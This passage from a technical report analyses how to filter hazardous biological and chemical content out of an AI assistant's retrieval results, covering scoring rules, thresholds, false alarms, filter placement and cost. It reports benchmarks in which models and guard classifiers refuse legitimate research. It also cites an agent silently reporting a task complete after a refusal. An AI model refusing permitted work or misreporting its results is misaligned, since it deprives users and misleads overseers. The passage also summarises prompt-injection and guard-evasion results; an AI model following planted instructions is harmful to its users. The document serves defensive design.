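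- Mean: (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n.
- Mean of the top k: the average of the k highest scores, where k is a small number such as 3.
- Linear softmax: Σpᵢ²/Σpᵢ, a weighted average in which each score is its own weight, so high scores count for more. It is one of the rules in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018), a study of sound recordings.
- Noisy-OR: 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). This is the probability that at least one passage is hazardous, provided that each score is a true probability and the passages are independent.

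The following table applies these rules to four invented pages, each with 40 passages:

| Page | Maximum | Mean | Mean of top 3 | Linear softmax | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous passage at 0.95, the rest at 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Hazard spread thinly, every passage at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Harmless, one ambiguous passage at 0.30, the rest at 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
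| Harmless, every passage at 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

The maximum passage score is the natural choice for a long, otherwise harmless page with one dangerous paragraph, because the harmless text can't lower it. However, it can't separate a page whose hazard is thinly spread from a harmless page with one ambiguous passage. Any threshold low enough to catch the hazardous page also flags the harmless one.

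The mean, by contrast, clearly separates the thinly spread hazard from both harmless pages, but it gives the page with the dangerous paragraph only 0.04, and adding more harmless text would lower that further. *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning* (2015) uses a rule based on the mean for images in which a drug has affected most of the cells. A manual that gives a little more of a dangerous method in every chapter is a similar case, but an ordinary paper whose hazard is confined to its methods section is not.

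The mean of the top 3 scores and linear softmax both separate the two hazardous pages from the two harmless ones in this example. Averaging the top 3 works best when a protocol runs over several passages that all score high. It is weaker when all the dangerous content fits into one passage, because the next two scores pull the average down. Linear softmax has a milder version of this problem. Both rules look promising for hazard filters, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of them on hazardous pages.

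Noisy-OR works badly on long pages. It gives the harmless page a score of 0.55 because 40 small scores combine into a large one. The result is also hard to interpret as a probability, since classifier scores are rarely true probabilities. *ResumeShield* (2026), which scores job applications for planted instructions, uses a modified version that in effect halves every score except the highest before combining them. Two findings of 0.5 then give 0.63 instead of 0.75. It also counts only text that one of its detectors has already flagged, so ordinary paragraphs don't raise the score, however many there are.

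None of these rules can make up for a classifier that gives dangerous passages low scores. Mendu and colleagues split 491 web pages into 500-character pieces, scored them with Perspective API, an automated service for detecting abusive text, and took each page's maximum score. This caught 51% of the toxic pages, and 80% of the pages it flagged were toxic. GPT-4o with a detailed prompt caught 79%, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. The researchers attribute Perspective's poor result to the narrow range of harms it was mainly trained on, so the gap doesn't show that taking the maximum is a bad rule.

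### Training on page labels

The choice of rule also affects training. Experts can label whole pages much faster than they can label every passage, but a page's label may not apply to every passage on it. Multiple instance learning trains the passage classifier using page labels. The developer combines the passage scores with one of the rules above, compares the result with the page's label, and adjusts the classifier to reduce the error. If the rule takes the maximum, the classifier learns to give at least one passage on a hazardous page a high score and every passage on a harmless page a low score.

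Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested this approach on speech. They trained the models using a list of the speech sounds in each recording, without their order or timing. The models then transcribed new recordings as sequences of sounds. The error rate was 41% for the model trained with the maximum and 91% for the model trained with noisy-OR. A model that also learned from the order of the sounds reached 15%.

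Noisy-OR failed because the model could match a label without finding the sound. For example, a score of 0.02 for each of 130 moments gives a combined score of 0.93. Wang and colleagues conclude that this problem limits noisy-OR to small sets. In a second experiment, on sounds such as train horns, noisy-OR and the maximum were about equally good at detecting whether a recording contained a sound, but the maximum was better at locating it. A hazard classifier trained with noisy-OR might similarly make good decisions about pages but fail to identify the passage to remove.

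Using the maximum also means that, in training, only the highest-scoring passage on each page affects how the classifier is adjusted. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reports that this can make training unstable. A developer could reduce the problem by starting from a classifier already trained on some labelled passages.

### How false alarms build up

O'Brien and colleagues applied the any-passage rule to the chunks of each document, with a very low threshold of 0.0105. This removed about 5% of the documents used in the last stage of training. That figure includes documents that were hazardous, so it is not a false-positive rate.

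The rule added fairly few false alarms in their case because each chunk could be long. The last stage of training used 50 billion tokens from 89 million documents, an average of about 560 tokens each, so the great majority of documents must have fitted into one chunk. A search tool that cuts pages into 250-word passages would divide a 10,000-word review article into 40 passages, each of which could trigger a false alarm.

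If the false-positive rate per passage is f and errors on different passages are independent, the any-passage rule wrongly flags a harmless page of n passages with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 0.5%, this is about 5% for a page of 10 passages, 18% for 40 and 63% for 200. The rule is therefore most likely to wrongly flag long documents, which are often the ones a researcher most needs.

To keep the false-alarm rate for a 40-passage page at 1%, the developer would need a rate per passage of 1 − 0.99^(1/40), or about 0.025%. That is one false alarm in 4,000 harmless passages, 20 times stricter than before. This rate would be hard to check, because a test on 4,000 harmless passages would produce only one false alarm on average. The developer would also have to raise the threshold to reach it, so the filter would miss more hazardous passages.

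The true rate for pages is usually lower than this calculation suggests, because errors on the same page tend to occur together. If a classifier wrongly flags one passage of a harmless virology paper, it is likely to flag others that use the same vocabulary, but together these errors produce only one wrongly flagged page. Overlapping passages strengthen the effect because they share some words. In the extreme case, where the classifier flags either every passage of a harmless page or none, the rate for pages equals the rate for passages, 0.5%.

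A more realistic example falls between these two figures. Suppose that 2% of harmless pages are about virology, and that the classifier wrongly flags 20% of the passages on those pages and 0.1% of the passages on all others. It still wrongly flags about 0.5% of passages overall, but with 40 passages per page, the filter wrongly flags about 6% of pages instead of 18%.

That lower average doesn't help virologists, because the filter in this example flags almost every harmless virology page and only 4% of the others. Correlation reduces the total number of wrongly flagged pages by concentrating the errors on particular subjects, so a developer needs to measure the false-positive rate separately for those subjects.

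The any-passage rule, which flags a page if any of its passages is flagged, gives the filter several chances to catch a hazardous page. If a page has three hazardous passages and the classifier catches each with a probability of 70%, the rule catches the page 97% of the time, assuming independence. The actual rate is lower because misses are correlated, and a classifier that misses one passage of an unusual protocol will probably miss the next.

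The safest approach is to set the threshold using scores for whole pages instead of calculating it from the error rate on passages. Chen and colleagues did this for their planted-instruction detector in BrowseSafe++. The detector scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest score for the page. They chose a threshold for each page format, using pages set aside for the purpose. In the final test, the detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages when they were in HTML and 7.40% when they were in Markdown. Those rates apply to planted instructions, but a developer could use the same method for hazards. The test set would need to include long pages, because a threshold chosen on short pages would produce more false alarms on long ones.

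### What to withhold after a flag

Once the filter flags a passage, the system can remove only that passage, that passage and its neighbours, or the whole page.

Removing only the flagged passage preserves the most useful text but may not remove all the dangerous text. Many systems overlap passages to avoid cutting a sentence or idea in half. Ghadamyari and Habibi used 512-word passages, each sharing 128 words with the next. With those settings, half of a flagged passage also appears elsewhere, split between its two neighbours. Each neighbour may score below the threshold because it holds only part of the protocol, and the model could then receive both parts.

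Withholding the neighbouring passages as well closes this gap. With the same settings, the three passages cover 1,280 words, about an eighth of a 10,000-word article. The system loses some harmless text on either side, and a long protocol may still continue beyond the neighbours. It would often be better to follow the page's own divisions and withhold the whole methods section of a paper or the whole post in a forum thread, since the next post may be by someone else and about something different.

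Removing the whole page is the simplest and surest way to keep the rest of a protocol from the model, but each false alarm then removes more harmless text. A doctor could lose an entire review article because of one paragraph, or a book of conference abstracts because of one entry. Anyone who can post a comment on a page could also make it unavailable to the assistant by pasting in dangerous text. If the filter removes several results and the system doesn't replace them, the model may have too little left to answer from, as happened in one of Ghadamyari and Habibi's tests.

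A sensible default might be to withhold the flagged passage and its section, and to remove the whole page only if several separate sections score high. The mean of the top few scores suits the decision about the whole page, if the system takes at most one score from each section. Extremely dangerous material could justify removing the page after a single flag.

The system has to record whichever action the developer chooses, because an agent can search again in different words and the ranking step may then select a passage next to the one the filter withheld. If the system stores flags by page and position, it can apply the same decision to the new passage. Without that record, the agent could collect most of a protocol over several searches, even though the filter flagged it the first time.

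## Thresholds, missed hazards and lost research

Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous pages but also withholds more harmless ones. How bad this tradeoff is depends on what people search for and how well the classifier separates hazardous pages from harmless ones on the same subject.

### What a flag is worth

Recall is the share of hazardous pages that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Neither number shows how often a flag is correct. That is precision, the share of flagged pages that are hazardous, and it also depends on how common hazardous pages are. If a fraction π of all pages is hazardous, recall is R and the false-positive rate is F, then

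precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

If one page in 1,000 is hazardous, more than nine in ten flags from a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate are mistakes. Out of 100,000 pages, the filter flags 95 of the 100 hazardous pages and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 95/1,094, or about 9%. If one page in five is hazardous, the same filter flags 19,000 hazardous pages and 800 harmless ones out of 100,000, and its precision is about 96%.

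The following table shows an invented classifier at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 1 page in 1,000 is hazardous | Precision if 1 page in 5 is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 10% | 1% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 9% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.1% | 41% | 99% |

The probability that a flagged page is hazardous therefore depends on the query. A flagged page is probably a mistake if the user asked about sourdough, but probably hazardous if the user asked how to make a pathogen spread more easily. The query also affects how far a developer can trust the pages that pass. At the middle threshold, about one passed page in 20,000 is hazardous for the sourdough query, compared with about one in 80 for the pathogen query.

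The 96% precision estimate is optimistic because it depends on the false-positive rate staying at 1% when the query changes. Most harmless results for a sensitive query, such as vaccine studies and outbreak reports, resemble hazardous material. If the filter wrongly flags 20% of them, precision falls to 54%.

A 1% false-positive rate is hard to confirm. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a tool that screens research plans for genome writing. The tool refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but a tool with a true error rate of 1.03% would do the same about one time in 20. The 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is therefore 1.03%. Eleven more plans without an error would have brought the limit just below 1%. The calculation treats the plans as independent, although they all came from a fixed set of templates. A developer who wants to confirm a 1% rate separately for virology, toxicology and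 other subjects would need about 300 harmless pages on each, with no false flags.

### One keyword list, very different error rates

O'Brien and colleagues published recall and precision for the first stage of their filter, a list of 6,178 biology terms. They had Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from the hazardous papers and confirm that each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in hazardous papers. A document matched the list if it contained two or more of the terms.

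On a test set of scientific papers and rewrites, the list had 98% recall and 58% precision. When the researchers added web documents, recall stayed at 98% but precision fell to 44%. This drop was almost inevitable because the web documents had all already matched the list.

The false-positive rate, calculated from the size of the test set, was about 53% without the web documents and 69% with them. Yet the list matched only 8.4% of documents in the main training collection, so its false-positive rate there must have been lower than that. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on which harmless documents a developer tests the list on.

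O'Brien and colleagues used a low threshold of 0.0105 because they preferred removing too much to missing hazardous documents. Raising it to 0.5, the classifier's other published threshold, cut the share of documents removed from the last stage of training from about 5% to 2%. Roughly 2.6 million documents, or almost a third of those that matched the keyword list, fell in the uncertain range between the two thresholds.

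It isn't clear how many of those documents were hazardous. The researchers released a model trained with the higher threshold but left it out of their main experiments.

### Tests on legitimate biology

In biology, the closest evidence on lost research comes from tests that send legitimate requests to models and their safeguards. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) combines 61 routine tasks adapted from published research with 46 invented tasks that conceal a hazard. In one routine task, the user wants peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom researcher might. In one hazardous task, the user wants help producing a protein from an attached sequence file but doesn't mention that the protein is toxic.

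The researchers tested 16 combinations of model and agent software. These refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the concealed threats. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than concealed threats. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model did any reasoning. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model declined only 4%.

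Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more threats, with a correlation of 0.91. One would expect this if the providers had set different thresholds on similar and rather poor scores. Wintermute and colleagues think the wording of the tasks drove both kinds of refusal. They also caution that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so refusing some of them may be deliberate.

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* (2026) tests the classifiers on their own. LatchBio, a biology software company whose staff helped write the benchmark, took 40 of the routine tasks and 33 of the threats and pasted their data files into the text. It then ran six openly available guard models (classifiers that check text for safety problems) three times on each task and took the majority verdict. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the threats but refused 22 of the 40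 legitimate tasks. Nemotron accepted 88% of the legitimate tasks but caught only 9% of the threats.

A guard model called Shieldstral outputs a score and lets the user set the threshold, but no threshold worked. Its average score was higher for legitimate tasks (0.072) than for threats (0.005), and its AUROC was 0.41, which is worse than guessing. A developer can use a threshold to trade one kind of error for the other only if the classifier ranks the texts in roughly the right order.

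This is one company's own measurement, made on requests with attached data, not web pages. Most of the guards had no special training in biology. The low catch rates are probably a poor guide to how many dangerous pages a retrieval filter would catch, because the benchmark's threats were hidden in data files, while a page with a dangerous protocol usually describes its purpose openly. The false flags are more likely to recur with a retrieval filter, since harmless pages contain the same technical terms as harmless tasks.

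*BioTIER*, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives a more favourable picture. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, had 15 experts write 542 prompts and sorted them into three sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers the most dangerous subjects, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens or getting round the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Models should refuse these for general users.
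- Biomedical dual-use research (149 prompts) covers subjects such as general methods of virus engineering. Models should refuse the public but could answer verified researchers.
- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless biology, including high-level questions about risky subjects. Models should answer everyone.

The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models ten times, without search tools. Three other models usually judged whether each answer contained what the user had asked for, unless the provider's filter had blocked it. Refusal rates on the two risky sets ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the prompts in the harmless set. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, the lowest share, and most of the prompts it wrongly refused were on subjects close to dangerous ones.

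Repeating the test in July gave the most useful result for filter design. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on risky prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the rate at which it answered harmless prompts had changed by no more than about two percentage points. Almost all of its refusals now came from a filter outside the model, and none had before. Lowering a threshold always adds some false flags, but better safeguards can apparently catch much more while adding few. In the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12, so any single measurement of a commercial system goes out of date quickly.

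### Chemistry and computer security

In chemistry, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, asked models how to make various molecules, including 50 harmless ones and 50 chemical weapons agents. They work for Onepot AI, a company that automates chemistry, and this is also a company's own test on requests. They identified each molecule in up to four ways, such as by its common name or its registry number. The table shows the percentage of requests refused at the highest reasoning setting, leaving out answers that disclosed something before stopping:

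| Model | Harmless molecules | Chemical weapons agents |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 66% |

GPT-5.5 refused almost as many weapons requests as Fable 5, with less than a fifth of the false refusals. Part of its advantage may come from recognising well-known molecules, because it did worse than Fable 5 on designer drugs, many of which are less familiar variants of controlled substances. Fable 5 also refused 75 of 800 very basic chemistry questions about properties such as a molecule's weight or number of rings, and most of those refusals concerned large biological molecules.

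*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts that student teams wrote while defending live systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. The refusal rate was 43.8% for hardening a system against attack, 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for reading logs.

Models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. Some of that gap may reflect differences in the tasks. The models are also old, but the problem seems likely to persist, because a defender who looks up a piece of malware needs pages that describe how it works.

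### Why names trigger false flags

A classifier can easily learn to treat the name of a disease or pathogen as a sign of danger, because dangerous text about a virus usually names it and most text on the web doesn't. But harmless texts about vaccine trials and diagnostic tests also contain these names, and training sets often include too few of them to correct the error.

The keyword list from O'Brien and colleagues includes "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "bioinformatics". An article that explains how vaccines produce lasting immunity could easily contain two of these terms, which is enough for a match.

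Trained classifiers can make the same mistake. In LatchBio's test, five of the six guards refused a set of genetic tools for *Salmonella*, a study of malaria control in mosquitoes and a study of how a meningitis virus binds to cells. Four refused an Ebola diagnostic test. Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and only three times to threats. LatchBio suspects that the guards react to names that appeared alongside outbreaks and infections in their training data.

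Removing a few words from a list would not solve this. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A predictor using only attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation reached an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing, while one using embeddings of the whole prompt reached 0.83. The models seem to have learned to refuse a broad range of attack-like text, which includes much defensive work.

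A classifier that depends on names can also miss hazards that appear without them. In the chemistry test, models were about seven percentage points less likely to refuse a request about a chemical weapons agent when it was identified by its registry number than when it was written as a structural formula. Using the common name instead raised refusals by about eight points.

Biological sequences are even harder to classify, because a toxin's sequence is just a string of letters. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind BioSafe-Guard, asked 32 models to design toxins and checked the results with software that predicts protein structure and toxicity. The best language-model judge recognised only 17.5% of the sequences that passed these checks. Nobody made the proteins, so their toxicity is only predicted. Still, a filter for scientific pages probably needs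 a separate tool for sequences, because a text classifier can't be expected to interpret them.

### When a page disappears without notice

Suppose a veterinary researcher asks an assistant whether a certain flu strain has ever spread between cattle. The filter withholds the only two papers that report it, so the model answers from the remaining results that it found no evidence of spread. The researcher now has a wrong answer and no reason to doubt it. If she is writing a review, it will omit the two papers, and her readers won't know they are missing either.

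A notice that the system withheld two results would prevent most of this damage. She could look for the papers in a library database, ask a colleague or report a mistake. Reports like hers would also help the developer find false flags, which are otherwise hard to discover because users don't complain about pages they don't know exist.

Notices matter even more for agents that work without supervision. Campbell and colleagues warn that a defensive agent may fail silently when a model refuses to help, reporting the task as complete while the system is still exposed. An agent could make the same mistake if a filter removes a page about the malware it is investigating. The filter should therefore notify the agent that content is missing, and the agent should include this in its report.

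The main objection to a notice with titles and addresses is that someone could run hundreds of searches and compile a list of the dangerous pages the filter withheld. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone how many results the filter withheld and give a general reason, but show titles only to verified users. That would still warn the veterinary researcher that the answer may be incomplete.

### Low or high

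Suppose the score p is the true probability that a page is hazardous. Let M be the harm from passing a hazardous page and L the harm from withholding a harmless one. Passing a page has an expected harm of pM, and withholding it has an expected harm of (1 − p)L, so the filter should withhold the page when p is greater than L/(L + M). If passing a hazardous page is 99 times as bad as withholding a harmless one, the threshold is 0.01. By this rule, O'Brien and colleagues' threshold of 0.0105 would imply that missing a hazardous document is about 94 times as bad as withholding a harmless one, though there is no sign that the researchers chose it this way.

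The case for a low threshold is that M could be enormous. A mistake that helps someone start an epidemic could kill many people, while a doctor who loses one review article can often find another that covers the same material. Dangerous methods may also appear on more than one page. If five pages describe the same method and the filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each, at least one gets through about 23% of the time. Moderately high recall may therefore give much less protection than it seems to.

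Very few people who fetch a hazardous page intend to misuse it, which is the first argument for a high threshold. M has to reflect both that small probability and how much the filter would hinder the people who do intend misuse. DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights anyone can download, gave substantive answers to 379 of BioTIER's 398 risky prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are available. An attacker can switch to another model, so the burden of the filter falls on researchers who need the page.

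This argument has limits. The BioTIER researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate, and a weaker model may give instructions that don't work. The argument also counts against almost any safeguard that only one company adopts, which is why Marshall and colleagues want all developers to meet a common minimum standard.

Using a single threshold is probably a mistake, because M and L vary so much between subjects. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging cyber requests on how much they contribute to an attack, the risk of that attack, its technical complexity, the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users would ask. A retrieval filter could apply similar judgements to types of page. Very few people have a legitimate need for instructions on evading DNA screening, so a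 low threshold there would block little legitimate research. General virus engineering has many legitimate readers, so its threshold should be higher. The classifier would need to score each category separately, which means more labelling and testing.

### Access by verified user

The harm from each kind of error also depends on who is asking. A virologist loses more than most people when a classifier removes a virology paper, and is probably less likely to misuse it. Marshall and colleagues recommend limiting the catastrophic material to people who test safeguards, while opening the dual-use material to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them. They also tag prompts about the pathogens and toxins under the tightest legal controls, so that a provider could restrict those even for verified scientists. Wintermute and colleagues likewise argue that a public assistant and a platform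 for verified life scientists should not have to meet the same standard.

A retrieval filter suits this arrangement because the provider can set a different threshold for each account. Asking users to state their credentials in the prompt would work much worse. In the security competition, prompts that mentioned authorisation had a refusal rate of 21.8%, compared with 11.6% for other prompts. When the researchers rewrote those prompts to remove the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attackers. An account setting avoids this problem because the filter doesn't have to assess whether the user's claim is true.

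The provider still has to verify the user, which is the hard part. Marshall and colleagues point out that scientists may share their login details, impostors may fake an affiliation, and institutions vary in how well they oversee research. Checking someone's identity also doesn't reveal their intentions. Other fields already verify users through their institutions, but nobody has done this systematically for AI and biosecurity. Strict verification would probably exclude some legitimate users, such as independent researchers and scientists at small institutions without a biosafety office.

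Some tiered access already exists. GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model with restricted availability and looser safeguards, was also in the chemistry test. It refused only 2% of requests for harmless molecules, but it also refused only 33% of requests for chemical weapons agents, compared with 97% for GPT-5.5. Because it refuses so few requests, most of the protection depends on who gets an account. A provider that raised the filter's threshold for verified users would rely on vetting in a similar way, and anyone who stole a verified account would get the same access as its owner.

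## Where the filter runs, and its latency and cost

A system can score a passage when it builds its search index, when a query has produced a list of candidates, or after the ranking step has cut that list to the few passages the model will read. The same classifier can work at all three points, but its position determines how many passages it scores, whether a user is waiting, and how many passages are left for the model after filtering.

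| Position | What the system can cache | Delay for the user | If most of the best matches are hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| At indexing | A score for every passage in the library | Almost none | Other passages take their places |
| Before selection | Scores for passages that earlier searches found | The time to score every new candidate | Other passages take their places |
| After selection | Scores for passages that earlier searches found | The time to score a few passages | The model receives little or nothing, unless the system finds replacements |

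### Scoring in advance

The best time to screen a fixed library is during indexing. The developer runs the classifier once per passage and stores the score beside the text, so a search only looks up the score. Storing the score is better than storing a yes-or-no decision because the provider can then change the threshold, or vary it between accounts, without rerunning the classifier. But a new version of the classifier requires rescoring the whole library.

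A dangerous passage that the classifier misses at this stage would also stay available to every search until someone rescored it. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that checks documents for planted false facts, not hazards, as they enter a library. An attacker got all 500 test documents past it by changing only the formatting, and the system's two later checks did not make up for the failure.

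On the live web, the assistant's developer usually doesn't control the index, but the system can still save the scores of pages it has already classified. It should look up a saved score by the page's text rather than its address, because a page can change. If the classifier also takes in the user's question or passages from other sites, the system can rarely reuse a score, because the score no longer depends on the page alone.

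### A test of filtering before and after selection

Ghadamyari and Habibi compared filtering before and after selection. Their filter screens for planted instructions and misleading pages, not for weapons knowledge, so its error rates can't be used to judge hazard classifiers. The timings and the effects of the filter's position are more likely to carry over.

They used decision models, which take a text and a fixed set of questions and output a score for each possible answer without generating text. Kev-4B, a publicly downloadable model with four billion parameters, scored each passage on whether it gives instructions to an AI, whether it is filler or meant to mislead, and whether it is relevant to the query. The filter didn't use the relevance score, but the timings include computing it.

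In the first experiment, when the search retrieved one of the forum-style pages with planted instructions, an eight-billion-parameter model followed the instruction 27.9% of the time. Cleaning up the page's code and characters and asking for a citation after every sentence cut this to 13.6%, and adding the Kev filter cut it to 5.7%. The filter wrongly removed 4 of 186 harmless passages that contained instructions for human readers. On questions without an attack page, 85.6% of answers addressed the question before the filter was added, and 86.2% did after.

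The second experiment tested position. Its design came from Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, who added machine-written pages to search results in growing numbers and suggested screening at indexing, but did not test it. Ghadamyari and Habibi took 200 questions, each with ten genuine passages, and added up to 20 misleading clickbait pages per question. A word-matching ranker picked the top ten, and the same small model answered from whatever passed the filter. The table shows the share of correct answers:

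| Position of the filter | One-third of the pool fake | Two-thirds of the pool fake |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44% | 28% |
| Top ten only, no replacements | 78% | 23% |
| Whole pool, before selection | 84% | 83% |

With no fake pages in the pool, accuracy was 84%. When two-thirds of the pool was fake, 92% of the pages in the ranker's top ten were fake. Filtering the top ten removed nearly all of them but left an average of only 0.8 pages per question. With 200 questions, the difference between 23% and 28% accuracy could be chance, but the filter clearly hadn't helped. Filtering the whole pool let genuine pages replace the fake ones in the top ten, but it meant scoring three pages for every one delivered.

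When a third of the pool was fake, filtering only the top ten results did almost as well as filtering the whole pool. Where the filter runs therefore matters most when it removes most of what the ranker picked. In hazard screening, that should happen only on sensitive queries, such as a question about virus transmission that returns ten papers with high hazard scores.

The recovery to 83% is probably optimistic for hazard screening. The fake pages had displaced genuine pages with the right answer, so removing the fakes brought that answer back. A hazardous page may itself be the best answer, and the harmless pages below it may not contain the answer. Nobody appears to have measured this. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for models that answer from retrieved text, has so far covered only the models' built-in safeguards, but it suggests using the tests to compare filters at different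 points in the system.

### Finding replacements

A system can also filter the top ten and then work down the list until it has enough passages. Filtering can leave too few results in database searches as well. In Alibaba Cloud's example, a search scans 40 rows and then applies a condition that only 10% of rows meet, which leaves about four results. pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* describes a remedy, which is to continue the search until it has enough results or reaches a set limit.

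If the filter withholds a share w of the candidates, delivering ten passages takes about 10/(1 − w) scores, which is 10.2 if it withholds 2% and 30 if it withholds two-thirds. An ordinary search therefore needs hardly more scores than filtering the top ten, and only the unusual searches where the filter withholds a large share need as many as filtering a large pool. Replacing withheld passages adds delay, because each round of replacements has to wait for the previous round's scores.

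The limit on the search matters more for hazards than for database rows. Suppose that 90% of the candidates for a query are hazardous, and that the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. On average, 1.25 of every ten candidates pass, including 0.45 hazardous ones. If the system continues until ten passages have passed, it scores about 80 candidates and delivers an average of 3.6 hazardous passages, because the filter has had eight times as many chances to miss one. Filtering a very large pool before selection has the same effect.

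A sensible rule would be to stop fetching replacements after two or three rounds and let the model answer from what it has, with a notice that the system withheld some results. If the filter removes most of the first ten results, the query will probably return more hazardous ones, so the system could use a stricter threshold for the replacements.

### What 200 passages cost

Kev-4B took a median of 76 milliseconds per passage on one graphics processor (GPU) that rents for $0.72 an hour, which comes to about $0.015 per 1,000 passages. Ghadamyari and Habibi also prompted two much larger general models as judges. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 0.65 seconds per passage and Llama 3.3 70B took 1.15 seconds, and each cost about $0.15 per 1,000 passages.

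Suppose an agent runs 20 searches and reads ten passages from each. It has to run the searches one at a time because it chooses each query after reading the earlier results, but the system can score the ten passages from each search together.

| | Kev-4B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage at a time | 15 seconds | 129 seconds | 229 seconds |
| Twenty batches of ten | 1.5 seconds | 13 seconds | 23 seconds |
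| Total cost | $0.003 | $0.03 | $0.03 |

Ghadamyari and Habibi didn't time batches, so the batch times are estimates based on ten passages taking no longer than one. That assumption is fairly realistic for the large models, which ran on a remote service that can spread requests over many machines. A single GPU has to share its capacity among the ten passages, so Kev would really take between 1.5 and 15 seconds unless the developer rents more GPUs.

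For a single user, adding almost four minutes to a 20-search task is a bigger problem than adding three cents. If the system scores three candidates for every passage it delivers, all the costs triple, and so do the times for scoring passages one at a time. The Llama judge would then need more than 11 minutes. A million such tasks would cost about $9,000 with Kev and $90,000 with either judge.

These comparisons favour Kev in two ways. The judges' times include the trip to a remote service, while Kev ran on a local GPU. Kev's price also assumes that the GPU is never idle. A GPU rented all day costs about $17, so a service that scores 10,000 passages a day would pay $1.73 per 1,000, over ten times the judges' price. The two prices are equal at roughly 117,000 passages a day. Indexing avoids paying for idle time, because the developer can rent a GPU only until the job is finished. At Kev's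 speed, scoring a library of ten million passages would take one GPU nearly nine days and cost about $150.

The judges ranked attack passages better than Kev, with AUROCs of 0.99 and above compared with 0.94, but they were hard to tune. Between 95% and 99% of their scores were exactly 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changes few decisions. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama judge wrongly flagged 18.3% of the harmless passages that contained instructions, compared with 2.2% for Kev. It also repeated the attacker's planted marker in 146 of its 1,529 replies on attack pages. A filter that writes text can be manipulated by the pages it screens, which is a reason to prefer one that only outputs a score.

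### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and an expensive check only on what the cheap one escalates. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂ per passage and the cheap one escalates a share p, then

average cost = c₁ + p·c₂.

With Kev as the first check and the Llama judge as the second, c₁ is $0.015 and c₂ is $0.148 per 1,000 passages. If Kev escalates 10% of passages, the average cost is $0.030 per 1,000, a fifth of the price of sending everything to the judge.

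The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built for training documents is a cascade. Its first stage looks up words from a list, which takes almost no computation and needs no GPU. This stage cleared 91.6% of the documents in the main training collection, so the trained classifier had to process only the remaining 8.4%. In the version that used the most computation, all the filtering work took 0.83% as much computation as training the language model. Less than a third of that went to running the classifier, and about half went to generating synthetic examples to train it.

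Anthropic uses a cascade on conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor to the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues trained on synthetic questions and answers. It is built around an exchange classifier, which judges the model's answer together with the conversation that produced it. The target is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared four systems, and none of these figures comes from retrieved pages:

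| System | Relative computation | Share of user traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with an activation probe as its first stage | 3.5 | 0.050% |

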